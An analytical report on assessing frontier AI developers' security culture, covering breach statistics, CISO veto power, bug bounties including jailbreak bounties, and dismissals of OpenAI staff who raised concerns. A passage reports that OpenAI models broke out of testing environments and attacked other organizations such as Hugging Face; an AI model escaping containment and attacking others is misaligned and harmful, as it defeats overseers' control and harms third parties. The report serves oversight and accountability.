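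Reverse causation could explain this pattern if boards set up committees after a breach and the company remains an attractive target. Better detection could also explain it, if new committees uncover old intrusions. *Identifying Data Breaches Timely* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2023) offers some support for the detection explanation, with a preliminary finding that companies with technology committees identified their breaches faster. A third possibility is that committees do reduce breaches, but only after a few years. All three explanations predict that new committees will look bad and old ones better, so a reviewer can't tell from the pattern which is right.

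Frank's much larger study, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, had the same difficulty. It covered 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches, or about one per 65 company-years. In a simple regression, most forms of board oversight and expertise were associated with more breaches, which Frank reads as a sign that companies adopt them after an incident. When Frank used fixed effects, which essentially compare each company with itself at other times, cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches.

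Reverse causation can also produce the second result, which seems to favor committees. Suppose every company has a 1.5 percent chance of a breach each year and committees have no effect. One company suffers a breach in year five and sets up a committee in year six. It had one breach in its first five years, a rate of 20 percent a year, and will most likely have none in the next five. The committee will then seem to have prevented breaches, even though the company's risk never changed.

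A reviewer can learn more from when and why a board created a committee than from the fact that it has one. A committee set up in a quiet year is a better sign than one announced the month after a scandal.

### A veto on paper and a veto in use

Whether the veto that RAND recommends works in practice depends heavily on who can override it. If the head of research can "accept the risk" of giving two hundred more people access to the weights, the CISO's refusal is only advice. If only the chief executive can accept that risk, the head of research at least has to raise the matter with them, which he or she would rather avoid.

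It makes sense for someone to be able to override the CISO. People blame a CISO for a theft but rarely for a delay, so a CISO whose decisions were final would probably refuse too much. The override should place some burden on the person who orders it. An executive who has to sign a written decision, with an expiry date and a copy to the board, will think harder than one who can give the order in conversation.

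For the same reason, it matters who is told about an override. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had. The case shows that a sign-off rule achieves little if a partner can go ahead without approval and the reviewers find out afterwards, although this dispute was about safety review rather than the theft of weights.

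A reviewer should check whether a CISO's refusal has ever held. Suppose the CISOs of two developers each considered 200 requests last year for wider access to weights. The first refused 12, and executives overrode two of these refusals and told the board about both. The second refused none. She may approve everything, like the approvers who signed in four minutes without reading. Or the engineers may know so well what she would refuse that they never ask for it. The number of refusals doesn't distinguish these cases, so a reviewer should also ask about requests that staff withdrew or narrowed after talking to her.

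The most persuasive evidence that a security chief can say no is a record of an expensive refusal, such as one that delayed a launch or left costly computers idle for a week. This is stronger evidence than a written veto policy, which is easy to produce, because a company is unlikely to delay a major product just to impress a reviewer.

### Who can say no at AI developers

OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from Palantir as its CISO in October 2024. Jason Clinton became Anthropic's CISO in 2023, Meta gave the title to Guy Rosen in 2022, and John Flynn has led security at Google DeepMind. Companies often announce these appointments but not departures, so some of these names may be out of date. xAI seems not to have announced a security chief.

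No frontier developer appears to have publicly and clearly stated whom the person responsible for securing its model weights reports to, or to have published a policy that lets its CISO block a training run, a launch or a grant of access. Internal policies may give CISOs this power. Where developers publicly describe who can stop work, they name board committees and senior executives.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-known case. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees by dismantling the old* (Morris, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and announced that the committee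 could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about the committee when they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

The committee has a documented power to say no, and it sits outside management. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. That is a respectable reason, but it means the public doesn't know whether the committee has ever used its formal power.

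The power to delay releases is also less useful against theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as training ends, or copy a partly trained version before that. If a committee delays a release for three months over poor security, the weights stay on the same poorly protected machines. To protect them, the committee would need the power to stop a training run or cut off access inside the company, but OpenAI's 2024 announcement mentioned only releases.

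Anthropic gives a comparable role to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions, receiving reports that the company was breaking the policy, and telling the board about serious violations. Because this authority covers training decisions, it is better suited to addressing the risk of theft than OpenAI's is.

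In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. An executive whose main work is making models more capable has an obvious interest in approving the next one. But a co-founder is hard to fire or ignore, so a refusal from him would probably hold even where an ordinary compliance officer might be overruled. There seems to be no public record of such a refusal on security grounds.

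A company can also avoid an override by changing the rule. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into force, it revised the standard to exclude employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The company may have had good reasons, but nobody had to overrule anyone, so the change would not appear in a log of overrides. A reviewer who asks for the log should therefore also ask for the policy's history.

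Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the board that would hear a security chief's appeal after a lost argument with the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it.

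On paper, an appeal would go to a board where most members are chosen by people with no financial stake in the launch. But after reading the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The right to choose directors is also poorly suited to a dispute about access to weights, which somebody has to settle within days.

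The filing's cover pages show who controls the board, but not which directors oversee security or whom the CISO reports to. A public listing could lead to more disclosure, because US rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, which managers are responsible for it, and whether those managers report to the board. Alphabet and Meta already file such reports. But the rules apply to the company as a whole, so a developer can comply without disclosing who may refuse access to its model weights or how often anyone has overruled them.

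## What does a bug bounty program show?

A public bug bounty is one of the easiest signs of security culture for outsiders to check, because a developer has to publish the terms to attract participants. By contrast, outsiders rarely learn what happens when a security chief says no. A bounty is also cheap for a large company, so a reviewer will usually learn more from how a developer handles the reports than from how much it offers for them.

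### From report to repair

Suppose a student discovers that she can read another customer's chatbot conversations by changing one number in a web address. She checks whether the product is in scope, meaning the developer lets outsiders test it and pays for reports of flaws. Then she sends a report with a proof of concept, a demonstration that lets the developer's engineers reproduce the flaw.

Engineers then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether somebody has already reported it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Google, where reviewers pass any real problem to the team that runs the product. Most reports contain nothing for a product team to fix.

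If the flaw is real, the product team repairs it and the company pays the student, in the order its rules set out. When several people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) found a median repair time of about 52 days for programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other companies. During those weeks, other people can waste work finding the same flaw. Many duplicate reports can therefore be a sign of slow repairs, although a popular program will attract some anyway.

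The last step is publication. OpenAI's policy is to assign flaws reported by outsiders a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software flaws (OpenAI, 2025). Anyone can then confirm that OpenAI accepted a report, but a CVE record seldom shows how long the repair took. The policy doesn't cover flaws that OpenAI finds through its standard internal processes, so a small number of entries may only mean that few outsiders looked.

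### Permission to look

A company can accept reports without paying for them. In a vulnerability disclosure policy, it tells outsiders where to send a report and promises not to sue people who follow the rules, a promise known as safe harbor. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers. Nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no such policy and they feared legal trouble. HackerOne sells bounty programs and has an interest in this finding, but it is plausible, since even the student in the example has technically read a stranger's private messages and could fear being sued.

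A missing disclosure policy is a worse sign than a missing bounty. Writing the policy takes little work, and a developer without one is discouraging people who want to help it for free. A developer may have better reasons for not having a public bounty, such as already running a private one, open only to people it invites. When HackerOne last published figures, 79 percent of its programs were private. Public programs attract 3.5 times as many participants as private ones, but they get roughly ten times as many invalid reports. A developer that opens its program to everyone before it has enough staff to read the reports could easily miss a serious one. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to set up bounties "when appropriate", so a developer can wait and still follow that advice.

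Secrecy is harder to judge. A company has good reason to ask a finder to keep quiet until it has repaired the flaw, but if the finder can never speak, outsiders won't know how long the repair took. Wang and colleagues mention critics of bounty programs who want common standards for reporting and disclosure, so that companies don't delay repairs.

### Software flaws and misbehaving models

AI developers also use the term "bug bounty" for programs that have little to do with break-ins. Some pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI has separate programs for different kinds of problems.

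| Program | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products and infrastructure | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, safety | Abuse and safety risks that are not ordinary security flaws | $7,500 (March 2026) |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak, one method that defeats the model's biology safeguards across the board | $50,000 (July 2026) |
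| Google, main program | Security flaws in Google and Alphabet products | $101,010 (July 2024) |

A jailbreak bounty shows that a developer is worried about misuse of its model. It is almost no evidence of protection against theft, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. When a developer cites its bounty as evidence of good security, a reviewer should check whether the bounty is for jailbreaks.

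The safety program is a partial exception. Quinn reports for the technology site Digit that it also pays for cases where a model returns proprietary information about its reasoning or exposes other OpenAI secrets. Such leaks could reveal some research know-how, though not the weights. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only make the model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* requires an application, and its top reward used to be $25,000.

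OpenAI and Google offer almost identical maximum rewards for security flaws before bonuses, but a maximum is a poor guide to what finders receive. After Google raised its maximum to $101,010, it paid an average of about $16,600 for flaws in its most sensitive systems.

The terms can also change quickly. SecurityWeek reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its separate program for open-source software. A reviewer should find out why a developer paused a program before counting the pause against it.

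### What bounties cost and what they find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the bounty programs for Chrome and Firefox over three years. Chrome's program cost about $580,000 and paid 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190, or roughly $3,000 each. The programs accounted for 28 percent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's.

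The study estimated that Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, compared with about $500 for one developer on staff, according to SecurityWeek. The programs were good value, since each accounted for about a quarter of the flaws its browser maker patched, at roughly the cost of one engineer.

An AI developer should probably expect less from a bug bounty program than a browser maker does. The code of Firefox, and most of the code of Chrome, is public, so bounty hunters can examine it on their own computers. The systems that hold a frontier model's weights run on the developer's own machines, and an outsider sees only what those machines send back.

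The low cost of a bounty program also makes it weak evidence of commitment. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computers can pay for one whether or not its managers care about security. Repairing the flaws that outsiders find is a greater sacrifice, because it takes engineers away from the next product. A habit of delaying features to make those repairs is therefore hard to fake, as is a security chief's expensive refusal.

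It is also hard to say how much safer each repair makes a company. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), another study of the two browsers, points out that a report's value depends on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the company's own experts found and patched it. A report is worth little if a routine scan would have caught the flaw a week later, but it could be worth a great deal if a spy service was already looking in the same place.

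All this research measures flaws, reports and payments. It does not compare breaches at companies with and without bounties, so a reviewer cannot use it to judge whether a developer with a bounty is less likely to have its model weights stolen. Reverse causation would also complicate such a comparison, as it does research on spending and board committees. Sridhar and Ng treat waves of publicly reported breaches as a possible reason companies start bounties.

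### Why the number of reports is misleading

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne data on more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in pay. Their estimate was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, so doubling the rewards would bring only 10 to 20 percent more reports. They concluded that bounty hunters work largely for experience, reputation or the good of others. One of the two researchers worked at HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that a modest budget is enough. Both acknowledge that their estimate is probably too low because they had no measure of how serious each flaw was.

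Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, studied what happened after the company raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010. The researchers could separate flaws by importance. Across all flaws, the elasticity was about 0.2, close to the HackerOne figure, but for the most sensitive systems the number of flaws rose from about 6 in the 18 months before the change (0.33 a month) to 20 in the 6 months after it (3.33 a month). Experienced participants had turned to more valuable targets, and a small group of very productive newcomers had joined.

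The estimated elasticity for those systems was 7.2, but with so few flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may explain part of the increase. When the researchers sorted flaws by the severity of the attack instead of by the system affected, the elasticity for serious flaws was only 0.26. Higher pay seems to have had more effect on where people looked than on how serious the flaws they found were.

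Most of the additional flaws found in Google's most sensitive systems after July 2024 were probably there already, since those systems can hardly have become ten times less secure in a single summer. The low count before then mainly reflected how few people were looking, so a reviewer would have been wrong to take it as a sign of good security.

A falling number of reports is just as ambiguous. Sridhar and Ng found that programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median program received four. The easy flaws may be gone, or the bounty hunters may have left for newer programs. As Sridhar and Ng summarize it, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), by Maillart and colleagues, found that the number of flaws found rises more than proportionally with the number of people looking, so losing participants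 disproportionately reduces it. A drop in reports is therefore a sign of better security only if about as many skilled people are still looking.

OpenAI's program rewarded 209 submissions from its launch in April 2023 to March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). That is about nine a month. The figure shows that OpenAI reads reports and pays for some of them, but not whether it had more flaws than other companies or just more people looking.

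### OpenAI's higher rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards again. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The limit for exceptional discoveries has remained $100,000 since March 2025, and bonuses for good reports and loyal participants can bring the total to $172,000.

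If Google's overall elasticity of 0.2 applied to OpenAI, quadrupling pay would produce about 60 percent more valid reports, though an elasticity is only a rough guide to so large a change. A rise in OpenAI's count in 2027 would therefore not necessarily mean that its security had got worse. OpenAI's pay increase is also concentrated on ordinary rewards, while the clearest response at Google came from raising the maximum reward for the most sensitive systems.

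OpenAI is applying the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for, and it will make up the difference on bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days. This treats those researchers fairly, although it can't prompt new discoveries from them because their work is already done. It also gives others less reason to delay reporting a flaw while they wait for the next increase. The policy is a small but decent sign of how the company regards outsiders who report flaws.

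### Reports written by AI

AI has made it much easier to write a convincing bug report, whether or not the report describes a real flaw. Suppose a developer received 100 reports a month in 2024, and 10 of them described real flaws. In 2026 it receives 1,000 a month, and 20 describe real flaws. If each report takes half an hour to check, triage has grown from 50 hours a month to 500, which is full-time work for about three engineers. The share of reports the developer rejects has risen from 90 to 98 percent.

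The danger is that 980 useless reports now delay engineers in reaching the 20 useful ones. The difference between the two years does not show that the software became ten times worse or that the developer grew hostile to outsiders. How long engineers take to confirm a serious report after it arrives is a better measure than the number of reports or the rejection rate.

Some of the additional flaws will be real, because AI is also good at finding real ones. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI discovers, in which the affected software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Developers can use the same tools to fix flaws in their own systems before outsiders find them, and outside reports would then fall because security had improved. OpenAI's bonus for high-quality reports may reduce the useless ones a little,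 since a made-up flaw has no working proof of concept, but sending a bad report still takes almost no effort.

### What bounty hunters cannot test

Bounty hunters normally start outside the company with an ordinary customer's access, and honest ones don't bribe engineers, break into offices or take a job to copy files. A bounty program would not have uncovered the recording device in OpenAI's conference room. The Frontier Model Forum lists bounties under finding vulnerabilities and covers insider threats and the protection of weights under separate headings.

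A researcher who finds a flaw that might lead to the model weights will usually not try to reach them. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes the security bounty as covering infrastructure as well as products, so a flaw in an internal server could earn a reward. But a responsible researcher stops after showing that the server is open and reports it. Only the developer's own staff can then work out whether an attacker could have reached the weights from there, and they may not want to publish the answer.

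Less honest finders can sell a flaw to someone else. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, has argued that people are more likely to report a flaw when criminals would pay little for it. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in the study's "other" category, which fits this argument, although financial companies may simply have fewer flaws. A complete route to a frontier model's weights would be worth far more than $172,000 to a rival state, so it is the kind of flaw a developer should least expect to hear about through its bounty.

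Inviting outside researchers in can test more than a bug bounty does, because ordinary bounty hunters have none of the inside access that RAND wants for a serious test at SL3. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced plans for its next internal security sprint, a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses, with researchers from the security company Cathedral. The researchers will work alongside OpenAI's own teams and use its models to challenge its defenses. How much the sprint reveals about the security of the model weights depends on the access Cathedral's researchers get.

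OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes an earlier sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to find, confirm and repair flaws across OpenAI as urgently as if they were responding to a real attack. The sprint is better evidence of commitment than a reward table because it took so much staff time. The results are harder to judge. OpenAI published weekly counts of urgent and high-priority findings that staff had marked as done, but it cautions that these entries don't prove the repairs were deployed and independently verified.

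## What happened to staff who raised security concerns at OpenAI?

The best-known dispute concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024. He says a memo he wrote about weak security was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure.

### A hacker in the staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, in a story that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two unnamed sources told the Times that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

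*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) reports that executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link to another country's government. They may have been right, but the FBI was best placed to check.

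Some employees concluded instead that China or another foreign adversary could also steal OpenAI's technology. Outsiders who judged the company by its public record in early 2024 would not have known about the intrusion.

### From the memo to the dismissal

Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Most public details of his case come from his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

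He says that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he describes as a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

He says OpenAI's leaders made clear within days that they were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. HR gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR employee told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

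The Times reported that Aschenbrenner wrote to the board after the forum intrusion, and took this to be the incident he had alluded to in the interview. That is hard to reconcile with the dates. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. Fortune (2025) also describes his time at OpenAI as a year. If so, he joined in about April 2023, after the intrusion, but he says he wrote the memo weeks before the incident.

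His vesting schedule may have been unusual, or he may have dated the incident from when he heard about it. OpenAI may also have had another serious incident that outsiders don't know about. The interview transcript once linked to a news item about the incident, but according to a later footnote, this was the wrong one. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's incident log could probably clear this up quickly.

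Around September 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote a separate document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future. He shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. The following spring, he says, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and the right level of security. The lawyer also asked whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

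By his account, the company then searched all his digital records, found the shared document and fired him. The Information first reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking. The other was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. It was unclear what either man had leaked.

### What each side says about the dismissal

Aschenbrenner says that when he and others pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential information in his document, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI is AI that can do anything a human brain can. He replies that the date wasn't sensitive, that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that the outsiders couldn't open a link to some internal slides. He also says that employees shared safety ideas with outside researchers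 all the time.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* points out that OpenAI had already announced a plan to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years. This supports him, though not completely, because an internal date for AGI is slightly different from a public research deadline and might interest a competitor. Still, it is hard to see how three researchers could have done much damage by knowing that date.

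Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming, because at first he couldn't remember who had received the document, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank. But he says the company told him explicitly that this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the warning he had received for the security memo.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment in June 2024. A month later its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

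The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. If sharing the document would normally have earned Aschenbrenner only a warning, but the earlier HR warning led OpenAI to fire him instead, he could truthfully say that he would have kept his job if he had never sent the memo to the board. OpenAI could say, a little less candidly, that it fired him for the leak and not for his concerns. The company could also distinguish between having a concern and bypassing managers to take it to the board. Bourgeois's brief statement did not address the HR warning or what managers told Aschenbrenner when they fired him.

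| Point in dispute | Who asserts it in public | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| HR warned him for sending the memo to the board | Aschenbrenner only | The written warning |
| HR called his worry about Chinese spying racist | Aschenbrenner only | HR's notes and the memo itself |
| The memo turned a warning into a dismissal | Aschenbrenner; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure | The dismissal file, and messages among the people who made the decision |
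| The shared document was harmless | Aschenbrenner; OpenAI treated it as a leak | The internal and shared versions, side by side |
| Employees often shared such drafts | Aschenbrenner only | Records of similar sharing, and what happened to those employees |
| OpenAI found the leak only after it began searching his files | Aschenbrenner only | The date and stated purpose of the investigation |

Nobody seems to have published Aschenbrenner's memo, and any judgment of HR's alleged remark depends on what he proposed in it. The remark is hard to defend if he asked for tighter access controls for everyone. But if he proposed treating Chinese colleagues differently, HR had a legal reason to object, since federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring people because of their nationality.

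He says OpenAI offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement limiting what he could say, and that he refused. The public has his account partly because he didn't sign. Outsiders would probably have heard much less from an employee who did.

### Later warnings from inside

In November 2026 Reuters published a broader account, also carried by AsiaOne, of internal warnings at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

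Their most specific complaint was about OpenAI's code. The company kept most of it in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

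OpenAI answered that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights and holds only part of the company's code. It has also restricted access to sensitive research, which one of the five people confirmed. By then it had reportedly moved some engineers to security work.

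The five people's account and OpenAI's reply can both be true. A spy with access to the main repository might learn a lot about how OpenAI builds its models without obtaining the weights. That would still be a serious loss, because a rival could use the knowledge to train a similar model.

The Reuters account makes it more plausible that Aschenbrenner's memo described real weaknesses, but it is much weaker evidence about why he lost his job. The five people mainly describe managers who did too little, and managers can neglect a warning without punishing the person who gave it. Reuters did not name the five, so readers can't tell whether Aschenbrenner was one of them. If he was, the account is not fully independent of his. Former employees with grievances are also more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones.

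Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was describing the industry's leaders in general, so his remark isn't evidence that OpenAI differs from its competitors.

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened version of a September 2026 Times story, describes emails that reporters saw. In them, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing or doing enough to secure them. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organizations,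 including the AI start-up Hugging Face.

These emails are better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting, because the people who wrote them did not yet know what would happen. They show how executives weighed a warning against a release date in at least one case. But the employees were worried about what the models might do during tests, which is a different danger from someone stealing the weights. The emails also do not show how many other warnings the executives acted on.

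Independent researchers had a similar experience, according to the same story. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of security flaws. Some of the flaws let them read employees' internal communications, and others would have exposed the company's code and customers' chat logs.

### The recording device

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) names him as Abdulrahman Alfozan, 35, who had worked there since July 2025. Around September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Alfozan was not authorized to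 enter the room, where executives often discussed confidential research and dealings with governments.

Prosecutors say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery, and that on October 5 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports the allegation that the bag contained his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

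Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. But they had not said what he wanted to do with the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The offense carries a maximum of five years in prison.

The Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters has not been found guilty. He is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and prosecutors do not appear to have alleged that he took model weights. In a motion for his release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.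 In October a judge ordered him held as a flight risk, but on November 24 the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. By December 3 prosecutors were asking to have the bond revoked, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the five people had described a different weakness from a hidden recorder. Another allegation fits their warnings better. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, an engineer could look up his superiors' travel and meetings using the company's own software.

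The case also makes it harder to dismiss worries about foreign spying as prejudice, but a charge against one Saudi engineer does not prove what Aschenbrenner wrote about China three years earlier. A developer that takes spies seriously needs to be able to question employees and search their files. OpenAI used the same powers on Aschenbrenner, so a reviewer cannot tell from an investigation alone whether a company is looking for a spy or for a reason to get rid of a critic.

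### Three more dismissals

Shortly before the arrest, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI called this a "breach of trust".

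*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publicly specify what they had done. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

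Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

This dispute was mainly about safety, and the three are not known to have warned that someone could steal the weights. As in the 2024 case, OpenAI accused researchers of mishandling confidential information, at least one of them said he had removed the sensitive parts, and outsiders could not see the evidence. The later case is more awkward for OpenAI in one respect, because the company had invited METR to investigate an incident. But that invitation didn't entitle METR to every internal document, and the researchers may have gone beyond what OpenAI had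 agreed to share.

The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals has discouraged others from speaking freely. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what they're allowed to say, and cautious people will say less than the rules permit.

### Retaliation, enforcement or both?

Several parts of Aschenbrenner's story suggest that OpenAI fired him in retaliation for his memo and used the leak as a pretext. These include the questions about loyalty, the search that apparently came before the discovery of the leak, and how minor the leak was. However, nearly all of this comes from him, and some of the details he gives point the other way. Senior people called the memo helpful before he sent it to the board, and OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him. The promotion is not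 decisive, since the praise he quotes from his promotion case came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who lost influence after the failed attempt to remove Altman. That attempt also suggests another motive, since managers might have fired him to punish disloyalty, without caring about security.

OpenAI may simply have been enforcing its confidentiality rules. Aschenbrenner admits sending an internal document to three outsiders. The company fired Izmailov for alleged leaking at the same time, and he is not publicly known to have complained about security. The 2026 dismissals also suggest that OpenAI punishes such sharing harshly, whatever the researchers' motives. But this explanation is wrong if managers told Aschenbrenner that he was fired rather than warned because of the memo. The dismissal file would be the best evidence on that point.

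Comparing him with other employees who shared drafts would also help, as long as the reviewer asks whose files the company searched. Suppose 40 employees shared similar drafts, and four of them had complained about security. The company searches the files of those four and four others, finds the drafts, and fires all eight. It has then fired every complainer but only 11 percent of the other employees, even though the list of dismissals looks fair because it contains four people from each group.

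A mixture of retaliation and enforcement seems the most likely explanation, because it fits most of what both sides have said. Many employers punish a second offense more severely than a first, so managers could have treated him as a repeat offender without setting out to silence anyone. But the first "offense" was telling the board about weak security. Directors are supposed to oversee the company, which is hard to do if employees risk a formal warning for informing them.

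Aschenbrenner shared the document in about September 2023 but has not said exactly when he received the warning. If the warning came first, he broke a rule after the company had told him to be more careful. If it came later, OpenAI used it to increase the penalty for something he had already done, which looks much more like retaliation. The dates in his personnel file would show which came first.

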